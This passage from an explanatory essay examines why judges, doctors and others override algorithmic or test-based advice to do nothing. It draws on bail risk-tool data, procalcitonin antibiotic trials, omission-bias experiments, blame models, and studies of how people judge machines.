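A judge may also override a tool because it is unfair or unreliable. *Arguing the Algorithm* (Adler, Picard and Flood, 2020) describes a 2019 statement by 27 researchers who considered the problems too deep for technical fixes. More than 100 civil and human rights organisations also opposed the tools. Critics object that arrest records reflect unequal policing, so a tool built on them can reproduce that inequality. Some companies keep their formulas secret, so defence lawyers cannot challenge how the software reached a score.

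In their statement, the researchers also criticised warnings of violence. In the data behind the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool, 8% of defendants with a warning for violence were arrested for a violent crime before trial, about four times the 2% rate among those without one. Jailing everyone with a warning to prevent violence would therefore have been needless in roughly 92 cases out of 100. This gives judges a strong reason to override advice to detain but no reason to override advice to release, since following that advice would rarely have led to an arrest for violence.

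Racial bias can enter through the overrides as well as the tool. The Intercept (2020) describes Kentucky research in which judges overrode moderate risk scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In New York, the tool recommended unconditional release for 78% of Black and 77% of white people facing violent felony charges. Judges followed that advice for 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white ones. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for factors such as criminal history and housing, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. Judges were giving extra weight to past convictions and unstable housing, although the tool's recommendations already accounted for both.

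## How often doctors override advice to withhold antibiotics

Doctors often have to decide on antibiotics before they know whether bacteria are making a patient ill. Waiting can be fatal if the patient has sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. But antibiotics do nothing against viruses, they can cause side effects, and heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Many hospitals therefore use a blood test to help decide when to withhold them. In a French intensive-care trial, doctors overrode 73% of the test-based recommendations not to start antibiotics. For recommendations to stop, published override rates range from 16% to 81%, partly because researchers gave doctors different amounts of time to comply.

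### A blood test with a cut-off

The test measures procalcitonin, a protein found at very low levels in healthy people's blood. Branche, Walsh and colleagues (2016) explain in *Provider Decisions to Treat Respiratory Illnesses with Antibiotics* that bacterial toxins cause the body to release more of it, while viral infections suppress its release. The level begins to rise within three or four hours and peaks within about a day. Póvoa and Salluh (2012) report in *Biomarker-guided antibiotic therapy in adult critically ill patients* that it halves every 22 to 35 hours once the cause has gone.

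In emergency departments, the usual rule for respiratory infections has four tiers, in micrograms per litre of blood:

- below 0.1: antibiotics strongly discouraged
- 0.1 to 0.25: discouraged
- above 0.25 and up to 0.5: encouraged
- above 0.5: strongly encouraged

Intensive-care units use higher cut-offs. They typically discourage antibiotics when the level is below 0.5, and advise stopping them once it drops below 0.5 or has fallen by 80% from its peak. At the halving times above, an 80% fall takes 2 to 3.5 days.

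This is a fixed rule that a nurse could apply by hand, not AI. It is relevant here because it turns a measurement into advice to withhold antibiotics, and trials recorded how doctors responded to that advice.

Only advice not to start antibiotics is a recommendation of inaction, and a doctor who overrides it has to write a prescription. A doctor can override advice to stop antibiotics by leaving the existing prescription in place, perhaps without having looked at the test result.

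### Advice not to start

Bouadma, Luyt and colleagues (2010) report the French trial, PRORATA, in *Use of procalcitonin to reduce patients’ exposure to antibiotics*. Of the 307 patients in its procalcitonin group, 89 had a level below 0.5 when they joined the trial. Doctors gave antibiotics to 65 of these 89 anyway, because they considered the patients infected. Póvoa and Salluh also express the 65 overrides as 21% of all 307 patients, but doctors were not advised against antibiotics for the other 218.

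The advice does not seem to have prevented many prescriptions. Only 4 patients in the procalcitonin group went without antibiotics at the start, compared with 15 of the 314 who received usual care. Doctors apparently followed the advice for 24 patients, which is hard to reconcile with those 4 unless most of the 24 were already on antibiotics or began them soon afterwards.

Branche and colleagues ran a trial at an American teaching hospital among patients with respiratory illness but no definite pneumonia. Doctors overrode 47 of 118 recommendations to withhold antibiotics (40%) and 7 of 30 recommendations to give them (23%). The difference was not statistically significant, and because the second group was so small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 34 percentage points.

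The 40% figure also combines never starting antibiotics with stopping them early. Doctors were counted as following the advice to withhold if the patient was off antibiotics within 72 hours of admission, so a doctor who gave them for two days and then stopped was not counted as overriding it.

Another intensive-care trial, PASS, used high procalcitonin levels as a prompt to start antibiotics or switch to broader ones. Póvoa and Salluh count 56 of 312 patients with a high initial level who received no antibiotics, an override rate of 18%. The rate in PRORATA was 73%, which suggests that intensive-care doctors accept advice to treat much more readily than advice to withhold. New York's judges similarly accept advice to intervene more readily in felony cases. The size of the gap between the two trials means little, though, because they had different patients and cut-offs.

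### Advice to stop

In two small trials that Póvoa and Salluh reviewed, doctors prolonged antibiotic treatment against the advice in 6 of 31 patients (19%) and 8 of 51 (16%). The second rate may be too low because the 51 patients were the trial's entire procalcitonin group, including any who never reached the cut-off and so had no advice to override.

*Efficacy and safety of procalcitonin guidance* (de Jong, van Oers and colleagues, 2016) reports on SAPS, a much larger Dutch trial. SAPS avoids this problem by counting only the 557 patients who reached a stopping threshold. Doctors stopped antibiotics within 24 hours for 243 of them, so the override rate after one day was 56%.

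The override rate after two days is less clear. The trial report lists 297 patients who stopped antibiotics within 48 hours and 17 who did not stop. Together with the 243, these add up to 557, but it is unclear whether the 297 include the 243. If they do, the override rate at 48 hours was 47%; if not, it was 3%. The 47% figure fits better with the rest of the report, which treats the 297 as all the patients whose doctors followed the advice.

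Override rates can be higher outside trials. Hohn, Balfer and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to a procalcitonin-guided antibiotic treatment protocol in patients with severe sepsis*, looked back at routine care in a German surgical intensive-care unit. The unit's rule was to stop antibiotics once procalcitonin had fallen by 90% from its peak or was below 0.5. Of 26 patients who reached this threshold, 18 (69%) were still on antibiotics more than a day later. In 24 of the 26, procalcitonin had fallen by 90% but was not yet below 0.5, so a doctor who looked only at the latest result would have seen a high level.

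Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Compliance of procalcitonin-guided antibiotic therapy in adult infectious patients in China* that 83 of 102 patients (81%) at two Beijing hospitals stayed on antibiotics for at least 24 hours after reaching the procalcitonin threshold for stopping. Two-thirds stayed on them for at least 72 hours.

Compliance figures don't always show which advice doctors rejected. *Impact of Complying with a Procalcitonin-Guided Stopping Rule* (Péju, Dargent and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at a French intensive-care unit followed the rule in 60 of 112 cases, or 54%. In 26 of the other 52 cases, they stopped antibiotics before the patient's procalcitonin level had fallen far enough, and four patients had no measurements. Doctors continued antibiotics against advice to stop in only 22 of the 82 cases where the rule gave that advice, an override rate of 27%.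 The study left out 97 patients who were still on antibiotics when they moved to another ward, some of whom might have raised the override rate.

Doctors also override human specialists who advise stopping antibiotics, so their reluctance to stop is not just distrust of a formula. At four hospitals near Chicago, infectious-disease physicians reviewed the records of patients on antibiotics. When they thought a bacterial infection unlikely, they paged the treating team and left a note advising it to stop the drugs. In *Adherence to stewardship recommendations for antibiotic discontinuation reduces antibiotic-associated adverse drug events*, Mulligan, Ismail and colleagues (2024) report that the teams continued treatment beyond 48 hours in 139 of 253 cases (55%).

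| Study | What counts as overriding advice to stop | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two small trials (Póvoa and Salluh) | Prolonging treatment despite a low level | 16% and 19% |
| Péju and colleagues | Continuing after the threshold | 27% |
| Mulligan and colleagues (specialists' advice) | Continuing for more than 48 hours | 55% |
| de Jong and colleagues | Continuing for more than 24 hours | 56% |
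| Hohn and colleagues | Continuing for more than 24 hours | 69% |
| Li and colleagues | Continuing for 24 hours or more | 81% |

Doctors' tendency to leave things as they are can't fully explain why they override advice. It would lead them to override advice to stop antibiotics more often than advice not to start them, but PRORATA's 73% override rate for advice not to start is higher than most of the rates in the table. The patient's condition also differs between the two decisions. At the start, doctors fear an untreated infection, whereas a few days later the patient has had several doses and may be recovering. None of these studies separates the effect of this tendency from the effect of the patient's condition.

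### The reasons doctors gave

Doctors in PRORATA prolonged antibiotics for 79 patients with low procalcitonin because they were unstable. They also stopped antibiotics for 39 patients whose level was still above 0.5, because the infection seemed cured. Both times, they gave the patient's condition more weight than the test. De Jong and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Netherlands, where doctors used low levels to support stopping antibiotics in stable patients but hesitated to stop them when patients were not yet stable.

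Whether doctors override the advice also depends on the patient's diagnosis. In the trial by Branche and colleagues, doctors overrode advice to withhold antibiotics for 12 of the 17 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia (71%), but for only 35 of the other 101 (35%). They overrode it less often when a laboratory test had found a virus (31%) than when none had been found (46%), though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that doctors want to know what a patient has, whereas a low procalcitonin level indicates only that a bacterial infection is unlikely.

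A year after the trial, 94 of the hospital's doctors and other prescribers answered a survey about an imaginary stable patient with a low level. Nearly all of them (97%) considered an unclear chest X-ray at least somewhat important in deciding to continue antibiotics, and half said the same about legal concerns. Only 35% said they would ever be willing to stop antibiotics in a patient with a clinical diagnosis of pneumonia. The respondents might have given different answers at the bedside, where nobody recorded their reasons.

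Changes in the test results over time may also influence doctors. In the German study, the level had risen again after the first measurement in 10 of the 18 patients whose doctors continued treatment, but in only 2 of the 8 whose doctors stopped. Hohn and colleagues think doctors took the second rise as a warning, even though the level later fell far enough to trigger advice to stop.

### Were the overrides right?

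*Do we need new trials of procalcitonin-guided antibiotic therapy?* argues that intensive-care doctors "wisely overrule" advice to withhold antibiotics, because procalcitonin stays low in many real infections. It puts the false-negative rate above 30% among patients with lower respiratory infections in 32 trials. That figure may be too high, since many such infections are viral and a low level is then the correct result.

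A test that misses 30% of bacterial infections could be reliable enough to justify withholding antibiotics on an ordinary ward but not in intensive care. Suppose that 30% of patients with a bacterial infection have a low result, as do 80% of patients with other illnesses. If 10 of every 100 ward patients have a bacterial infection, 3 of them will have a low result, along with 72 of the other 90. A ward patient with a low result then has a 3 in 75, or 4%, chance of having a bacterial infection. If 60 of every 100 intensive-care patients have one, the chance rises to 18 in 50, or 36%, and few doctors would withhold antibiotics from a critically ill patient at that level of risk.

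The 10% is close to the 9–10% of patients in whom Branche and colleagues identified bacteria. The other percentages are invented. The intensive-care rule also discourages antibiotics at levels between 0.25 and 0.5, where the emergency-department rule encourages them, so it allows more missed infections among the patients they would harm most.

None of the seven intensive-care trials that Póvoa and Salluh reviewed examined what happened to patients whose doctors overrode the advice, which would be the most direct test of whether the overrides were right. In the study by Branche and colleagues, 12 patients with an admission diagnosis of pneumonia stayed on antibiotics despite a low level. Laboratory tests found bacteria in three and only a virus in another three. The overrides were probably right for the first three and needless for the second three, but it isn't known whether the other six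 patients needed antibiotics.

Comparisons of death rates are harder to interpret:

| Study | Deaths when doctors stopped as advised | Deaths when they continued |
|---|---|---|
| Hohn and colleagues, in intensive care | 1 of 8 | 6 of 18 |
| Li and colleagues, stopping within 24 hours | 3 of 19 | 11 of 83 |
| Mulligan and colleagues, within 30 days | 5% of 114 | 3% of 139 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the numbers are too small to rule out a large benefit or harm. Doctors also tend to continue treatment in sicker patients. If more of those patients die, the antibiotics may have done nothing, or they may have prevented even more deaths.

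The harm from continuing antibiotics is easier to see. Mulligan and colleagues attributed 34 side effects to antibiotics among the 139 patients who continued and 9 among the 114 who stopped, or about 24 and 8 per hundred patients. The most common were blood abnormalities and nausea. The people who judged whether an antibiotic had caused each problem knew which group the patient was in, which may have exaggerated the difference.

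Randomised trials avoid the bias towards sicker patients by assigning patients to groups by chance. In SAPS, 20% of patients in the procalcitonin group died within 28 days, compared with 25% under usual care. In PRORATA, 30% of the procalcitonin group died within 60 days, compared with 26% under usual care. *Biomarker-guided antibiotic duration for hospitalized patients with suspected sepsis* (Dark, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of the stopping trials, ADAPT-Sepsis, which had 2,760 patients at 41 British intensive-care units. Within 28 days, 20.9% of patients died with procalcitonin advice and 19.4% without it. The true difference could be as large as 5.3 percentage points, just within the 5.4 points that the researchers had agreed in advance to accept as safe.

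These trials show that giving doctors the advice is reasonably safe when they are free to reject it, but not that following it every time would be safe. If doctors in SAPS had stopped antibiotics in all the unstable patients who reached the threshold, more of them might have died, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine this from their trial. Even with overrides, proven reinfections were more common in the procalcitonin group (5% compared with 3%). Across both groups, doctors blamed 16 of 61 recurrent infections on too short a first course of antibiotics. Some of those in the procalcitonin group may have followed a false all-clear from the test, though doctors who knew that a test had prompted them to stop may also have been quicker to blame stopping early.

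A trial could test the overrides themselves by waiting until a doctor wanted to reject the advice and then randomizing whether treatment continued. Ethics committees would probably not allow this for the sickest patients, but it would be easier to justify for patients like many of those in the American trial ProACT, who had suspected respiratory infections and were mostly not critically ill. Malley, Yabes and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of adherence to procalcitonin antibiotic prescribing guideline recommendations*, examined the 218 patients in that trial to whom emergency doctors prescribed antibiotics despite a low procalcitonin level. They classed 65 as high-risk because of a new shadow on the chest X-ray or at least two other warning signs. Another 136 were at medium risk, with no new shadow and at most one warning sign, and 17 were at low risk. These risk levels show how hard each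 decision was, not whether it was correct, but they suggest that most of these doctors were not facing an emergency.

### How overrides can cancel a tool's effect

ProACT randomly assigned 1,656 patients at 14 hospitals to usual care or to care by doctors who received procalcitonin results and the four-tier guideline. It found no reduction in antibiotic use. Doctors had followed the guideline only 64.8% of the time, so Malley and colleagues used the trial's data to simulate what would have happened if they had followed it more often:

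1. They left the usual-care group unchanged, at an average of 4.3 days on antibiotics within a month.
2. In the procalcitonin group, they identified the patients who had received antibiotics in hospital despite a level of 0.25 or below.
3. They picked some of these patients at random, just enough to reach a chosen adherence rate, and deleted the antibiotics that went against the guideline.
4. They compared the two groups again, and repeated the random selection 1,000 times for each rate below 100%.

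| Simulated adherence in hospital | Average days on antibiotics | Difference from usual care | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.1 | −0.2 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 3.9 | −0.4 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 3.8 | −0.5 | 0.09 |
| 84% | 3.7 | −0.6 | 0.048 |
| 100% | 3.4 | −0.9 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the advice had no effect, and researchers conventionally require it to be below 0.05. The trial would therefore have found a reduction only if doctors had followed advice to withhold antibiotics about 84% of the time. No hospital in ProACT reached that rate, with adherence ranging from 39.5% to 83.3%, and the largest of the successful European trials reached only 79.3%.

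Antibiotic use falls steadily as adherence rises, by about a tenth of a day for each additional 5 percentage points. At 84% adherence, the total reduction becomes large enough for a trial of this size to distinguish it from chance. A trial with twice as many patients could have detected the reduction at roughly 75% adherence.

The simulation may also overestimate the saving. It removes overrides at random, whereas real doctors would probably give up the ones they felt least strongly about. If the patients in those cases were less ill and on shorter courses, the saving would be smaller. The simulation also assumes that no patient would have been harmed by going without the antibiotics and needed more treatment later.

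Perfect adherence to the advice in the emergency department alone would have cut average antibiotic use by only 0.3 days, too small a difference for the trial to detect. Many of the prescriptions came later, from other doctors. Among 469 patients with a low level whose hospital doctors had at first withheld antibiotics, 172 (37%) received them after going home. The patients had left with a letter explaining the trial, the guideline and their last result, but doctors outside the hospital couldn't repeat the test because American regulators had approved it only for hospital use. If doctors had withheld antibiotics from all these patients after discharge, average use would have fallen by 1.7 days, almost twice the saving from perfect adherence in hospital. Some of the 172 may have developed a bacterial infection in the meantime, which would have made the new prescription sensible.

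Advice to withhold antibiotics can reduce their use even when doctors often override it. In SAPS, doctors followed the advice within a day for only 44% of patients, yet the typical course of antibiotics fell from seven days to five. In ProACT, they followed it 65% of the time with no measurable effect. The benefit depends on how many prescriptions the advice changes. Doctors in ProACT would have withheld antibiotics from many patients with low procalcitonin levels anyway, so the advice didn't change those patients' treatment. The SAPS patients were all on antibiotics already, so the advice could shorten their courses by leading doctors to stop sooner.

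ADAPT-Sepsis came closest to testing a machine's recommendation on its own. Its software sent doctors a daily written recommendation without the test result, so they could not see how far below the cut-off a patient was. Dark and colleagues give no override rate in the main article, but average antibiotic use within 28 days fell from 10.7 days to 9.8 in the group for which the software based its advice on procalcitonin. Total use hardly changed in the group for which it used C-reactive protein, an older marker of inflammation. Doctors received advice to stop about equally often with either marker, but the most strongly worded advice came earlier and more often with procalcitonin.

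## Why people reject or accept advice to do nothing

New York's judges overrode 70% of recommendations for unconditional release in violent felony cases, and doctors in a French trial overrode 73% of recommendations not to start antibiotics. Omission bias should make such advice easy to follow, since psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from not acting, and so prefer not to act. One explanation for both findings is that people avoid the choice that would be harder to defend if it went wrong. In a laboratory story that choice is usually the harmful act, but for someone whose job is to stop rockets, crimes or infections, it is usually the failure to step in.

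### The preference for harmful omissions

In 1990, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that a flu epidemic gave their child a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people would vaccinate only if the vaccine's death rate was well below 9 in 10,000. This group tolerated about 5 in 10,000 on average, and some tolerated no risk. A parent who refuses a vaccine that kills 6 in 10,000 accepts a higher chance of losing the child to avoid causing the death.

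The reluctance to vaccinate shrank sharply when the researchers said the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. People seem to object most to an act that hurts someone who would otherwise have been safe.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students to judge John, a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a final. John knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when the opponent orders it. 37 students (65%) thought silence was less immoral, and one thought it was worse. The students also judged a witness who misleads the police about a car accident, either by lying or by keeping quiet. In this case, 39 (68%) judged silence less harshly, and none judged it more harshly.

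The effect was weaker in a follow-up in which John was just about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it. Of the 35 people who saw equal intentions behind speaking and staying silent in at least one story, 12 still judged speaking more harshly.

Another of their experiments more closely resembles a decision aid because it gave the risks as percentages. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment would remove that risk but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. Forty-eight people rated both options from the viewpoints of a physician, a patient and a health official. In 19 of the 144 comparisons (13%), they preferred doing nothing, although it was more dangerous. When the researchers swapped the percentages, people preferred the more dangerous treatment in 3 of 144 comparisons (2%). People leaned towards inaction, but usually not enough to choose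 the larger risk when they could see both numbers.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans. Each person read only one ending per story, so they couldn't compare speech with silence. People still judged the harmful act as more immoral than staying silent, by a little under half a standard deviation. But they attributed slightly more regret to the person who had stayed silent. Earlier research on regret had found the opposite.

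The vaccination studies are more controversial. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether they show an omission bias. Jamison and colleagues describe one objection, that naming a maximum tolerable risk is complicated and a plain choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test. The replication doesn't settle this, because its participants judged other people's morals rather than choosing between risks.

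Even if omission bias is real, it may have little effect on an air-defence crew. In the stories above, the act injures somebody, whereas an interceptor fired at a harmless rocket usually injures nobody. Similarly, a needless course of antibiotics often does no harm that the doctor notices. Judges' behaviour is harder to explain, because detention plainly harms the defendant.

*The omission strategy* argues that people choose omissions because others condemn them less than actions, an explanation that could also apply to judges. Observers are harsher on someone who poisons a victim than on someone who withholds the antidote, so a person who expects to be judged has a reason to prefer withholding. By the same logic, the preference should reverse wherever observers condemn inaction more.

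### When doing nothing breaks the norm

A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a direction at about the same moment as the kicker. *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analysed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre for 18 of them (6.3%) and saved 6 of those (33%). They jumped left or right for the other 268 and saved 36 (13%).

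Bar-Eli and colleagues explain this with norm theory, which the psychologists Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. A bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine a better one, which is easier when they did something unusual. In most situations the normal thing is to leave matters alone, so people regret a bad outcome more if they acted. But goalkeepers normally jump, so they feel worse about conceding a goal if they stood still.

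A survey of 32 top Israeli goalkeepers gives this some support. Twenty-five considered jumping more normal than staying in the centre. The goalkeepers also rated how bad they would feel about conceding a goal after each option. Eleven would feel worse after staying and 4 after jumping. The other 17 gave every option the same rating, and 15 of those chose the maximum.

The 33% save rate probably exaggerates the advantage of staying. When goalkeepers stayed, 10 of the 18 kicks (56%) went to the centre, compared with 29% of all kicks. Those goalkeepers were lucky or had guessed well. They saved 6 of the 10 central kicks, so a goalkeeper who stayed for kicks at random would save about 17% (0.29 × 0.6). The same method gives 11% or 12% for always jumping to one side. This estimate still favours staying, but by about 5 percentage points instead of 20, and it depends on just ten kicks.

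*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) rejects Bar-Eli and colleagues' finding that goalkeepers should stay in the centre more often. It adds data on 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and treats each kick as a game between two players who anticipate each other. If goalkeepers stayed more often, they would soon face more shots at the corners. On this analysis, they already behave close to optimally, and jumping is a sensible rule of thumb. Bar-Eli and colleagues accept that their advice holds only while kickers keep aiming as they do now. This objection doesn't apply to advice that an air-defence crew hold fire, because an unguided rocket bound for a field won't change course in response.

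If which error hurts more depends on the norm, a person's role should matter a great deal. Battery crews are expected to shoot down rockets and doctors to treat patients, so those who do nothing have to justify it. Instructions can also make restraint normal, which may be one reason judges in the mid-Atlantic city, whose instructions favoured release, overrode release recommendations much less often than New York's judges did.

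A bad outcome can also make action the norm. Bar-Eli and colleagues cite experiments in which people thought it more normal for a football coach to change the team after a defeat than to leave it unchanged. Similarly, the Israeli Air Force changed its interception orders after a rocket fell near Ben-Gurion Airport.

### Who gets blamed for which mistake

When a crew lets a rocket through and it kills someone, an inquiry can find out who was on duty. A needless interceptor launch costs money and a needless detention keeps a defendant in jail for weeks, but neither causes a death for an inquiry to investigate. An unneeded antibiotic may cause side effects after the patient has gone home, and few people will trace them to the doctor who prescribed it.

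Hindsight can make a sound decision to do nothing look wrong. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated identical decisions as better or worse depending on how they turned out, even when they knew everything the decision-maker had known. A crew that does nothing because a forecast correctly puts the risk at 4% will look careless in the one case in 25 when the rocket hits.

Regret about acting also depends on learning what would have happened otherwise. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, used a story about changing a production process. People thought changing the process was better than leaving it alone when the outcome was unknown, but worse once the decision-maker had learned that leaving it alone would have turned out even better. A judge who detains someone never learns what would have happened if the person had been released, and so lacks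 the knowledge that makes people regret acting.

The table illustrates this difference with invented numbers. Society loses 9 units when a harm gets through and 1 unit when someone acts needlessly. The decision-maker feels both losses in full, plus 40 units of blame when a harm gets through.

| | Harm would have followed | No harm would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts | Society 0, decision-maker 0 | Society 1, decision-maker 1 |
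| Person holds back | Society 9, decision-maker 49 | Society 0, decision-maker 0 |

At a 4% risk of harm, society's average loss is 0.36 units from holding back (4% of 9) and 0.96 from acting (96% of 1), so the machine should advise holding back. The decision-maker's average loss is 1.96 from holding back (4% of 49) and still 0.96 from acting, so someone who believes the forecast completely will still override the advice. This person acts whenever the risk is above 2%, although society does best if people act only above 10%.

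### How advice changes the cost of a mistake

Besides supplying a forecast, a machine's recommendation can change the consequences of a mistake for the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge or doctor who faces an extra penalty for an error made against the machine's advice. The penalty might be an audit, a reprimand or the feeling of having lost something that the advice would have secured.

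Let *N* be the loss from a needless action and *H* the loss from a harm let through. Let *x* be the extra penalty for acting needlessly against advice to hold back, and *y* the extra penalty for letting a harm through against advice to act. With a probability of harm *p*, a person advised to hold back expects to lose *p* × *H* by following the advice and (1 − *p*) × (*N* + *x*) by overriding it. Setting the two equal gives the highest risk at which the person will still hold back:

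- without the extra penalties: *N* / (*N* + *H*)
- after advice to hold back: (*N* + *x*) / (*N* + *x* + *H*)
- after advice to act: *N* / (*N* + *H* + *y*)

The person's estimate of the probability *p* already takes the recommendation into account, so these shifts are in addition to any change the advice makes to that estimate. With *N* = 1, *H* = 9 and no penalties, the person holds back when the risk is no more than 10%. If *x* = 1, advice to hold back raises this limit to 18%. If *y* = 5, advice to act lowers it to about 7%.

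The model therefore predicts that people will override recommendations of inaction less often, because following them is safer for the person deciding. McLaughlin and Spiess regard this as a problem because a judge with good private reasons to disagree may still follow the recommendation, and the outcome is sometimes worse than with no recommendation. They propose making less use of whichever recommendation people are too afraid to contradict, and adding a "don't know" answer for borderline cases.

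Their main model assumes that, apart from these penalties, the person weighs the two errors as society does. The blame in the table breaks that assumption. Call the blame for a harm let through *B*, and suppose that having followed official advice removes an amount *C* of it. The limit after advice to hold back becomes

(*N* + *x*) / (*N* + *x* + *H* + *B* − *C*)

This is lower than society's limit of *N* / (*N* + *H*) whenever (*B* − *C*) / *H* is greater than *x* / *N*. That happens when the blame left after subtracting the cover, divided by the harm, is greater than the penalty for a needless override divided by the cost of needless action.

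Suppose a person faces a 4% risk of harm if they do nothing, and 40 units of blame if that harm occurs. They will follow advice to do nothing only if the advice removes at least 25 of those units. A penalty of just over 1 unit for each needless override would work equally well, because at a 4% risk, overrides are needless 24 times as often as they prevent harm. The penalty requires someone to detect needless overrides. Air forces could do this from radar records of where rockets were heading, but courts have no equivalent record.

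Cover from blame can also improve decisions in this version of the model. When blame pushes people to act too readily, advice that removes some of it moves them back towards the right threshold for acting. The advice does harm only if it removes so much blame that people hold back when they have good reason to act.

Kentucky judges already had risk predictions when the state added a recommendation to waive money bail. The effect Albright found therefore fits the idea that recommendations protect judges from blame better than the idea that they provide new information, though this is only a partial test. Most judges still overrode the recommendation more often than not, so the protection was evidently too weak for many of them.

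### Blame for machines that hold back

How well a machine's advice protects people from blame may depend on how people judge machines. Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, but experiments support this pattern only in some situations. Where it holds, a machine that advised restraint would attract extra blame whenever harm followed.

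In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a story in which a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI can divert a runaway train in a coal mine, killing one miner but saving four. People blamed the human more for diverting the train and the robot more for leaving it alone. But this pattern appeared only with drawings of a mechanical-looking robot, not a human-looking one. Other studies in the same laboratory had shown that changes in wording, such as describing the choice as directing the train "toward the single miner", could also remove the pattern.

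A different story produced a different result in *AI in the Sky*, where people criticized a human more than machines for holding back. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked 720 people about a missile strike on terrorists planning a suicide bombing. Commanders have approved the strike, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. More people thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel (26%) than to launch (15%). For the two machines, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. Blame followed a similar pattern.

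A second study with 549 people found the same difference in blame between a human and an AI. In a third, with 556 people, the researchers mentioned only once that the drone was autonomous, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Similar shares of people, between 80% and 83%, said that the pilot and each of the machines should launch. Malle and colleagues therefore think that the difference in blame comes from the excuses available. A pilot who launches is carrying out an approved decision, while one who cancels is going against it. When the story gave the pilot full authority to decide, the extra blame for cancelling fell from more than 20 points on a 100-point scale to 8.5, though this change narrowly missed statistical significance.

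The commanders' approval protected the pilot from blame, so advice to hold fire may protect a crew mainly when commanders have adopted it as policy. The officer who let the rocket fall near Ben-Gurion Airport could point to such a policy, but a soldier who merely agreed with a computer may have a weaker excuse.

Many people don't think a machine can be blamed. In the first drone study, 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone denied that the machine could make moral decisions. The analysis excluded these people, most of whom had assigned the machine little or no blame. If people with such views still want to hold somebody responsible for a death, the crew and its commanders are the obvious candidates.

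Earlier studies found that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice a few to save many when the alternative is to do nothing. *Innocence over utilitarianism* removed that alternative in eight experiments with 3,752 participants, in which the robot had to choose whom to rescue. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. They evidently don't want robots simply to save as many lives as possible.

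*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 experiments and concludes that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If a machine advises restraint at a 4% risk and the harm then occurs, people may remember the harm and give the machine no credit for a sound forecast. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found across nine studies that people dislike letting machines make moral decisions, including legal, medical and military ones. A person who blames a death on the computer's advice may therefore get little sympathy.

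In nearly all of these experiments the machine makes the decision, whereas a judge, doctor or soldier using a decision aid still makes the final decision. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about how much blame a person avoids by following a machine's advice not to act.

### Overriding the machine to look competent

People may also override advice because they care what others think of them, even if nobody will punish a mistake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes a test of this in which 220 Americans sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". After each answer, they saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. One randomly chosen picture determined whether they earned a $5 bonus, so they had a financial reason to be accurate but none to look independent.

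All participants knew that Almog would tell them in a short video call after the task whether they had won. Half also knew that he would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Expecting this review made them switch 4.5 percentage points less often, or in about two fewer rounds out of 50, and lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points. They were also 55% more likely to report feeling uncomfortable about the call.

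The effect is small, but participants were under little pressure, facing only one or two minutes with a stranger. Almog expects stronger effects among colleagues who meet every day. The experiment did not test advice to do nothing, because participants named a picture whether they kept their own answer or switched to the AI's. Advice to hold back might make the problem worse, since a person who follows it can appear to have contributed neither a judgement nor an action.

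Image concerns also complicate the use of advice as cover from blame. For the advice to protect it after a disaster, a crew needs a record showing that it followed the computer, but on an uneventful day the same record may make the crew look as if it contributes nothing. Agencies could weaken this effect by making it normal to consult the machine. Almog cites a study of child-protection workers deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. Their managers encouraged them to use an algorithm's advice in team meetings and trained them to recognise when they had information the algorithm lacked. In that setting, the advice improved their decisions.

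## How accurate forecasts and stated probabilities affect trust

Fear of blame can make a crew override a forecast it believes. A crew may also override advice because it doubts the forecast, and whether that doubt is reasonable depends on the forecast's record. Judging that record takes some work, because a 4% chance of a hit is consistent with both a hit and a miss.

### Measuring calibration

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that about 4 in 100 events given a 4% chance actually happen. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe several ways to check this. One is to draw a reliability diagram:

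1. Sort past forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%.
2. For each bin, calculate the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event happened.
3. Plot the share against the average stated probability.

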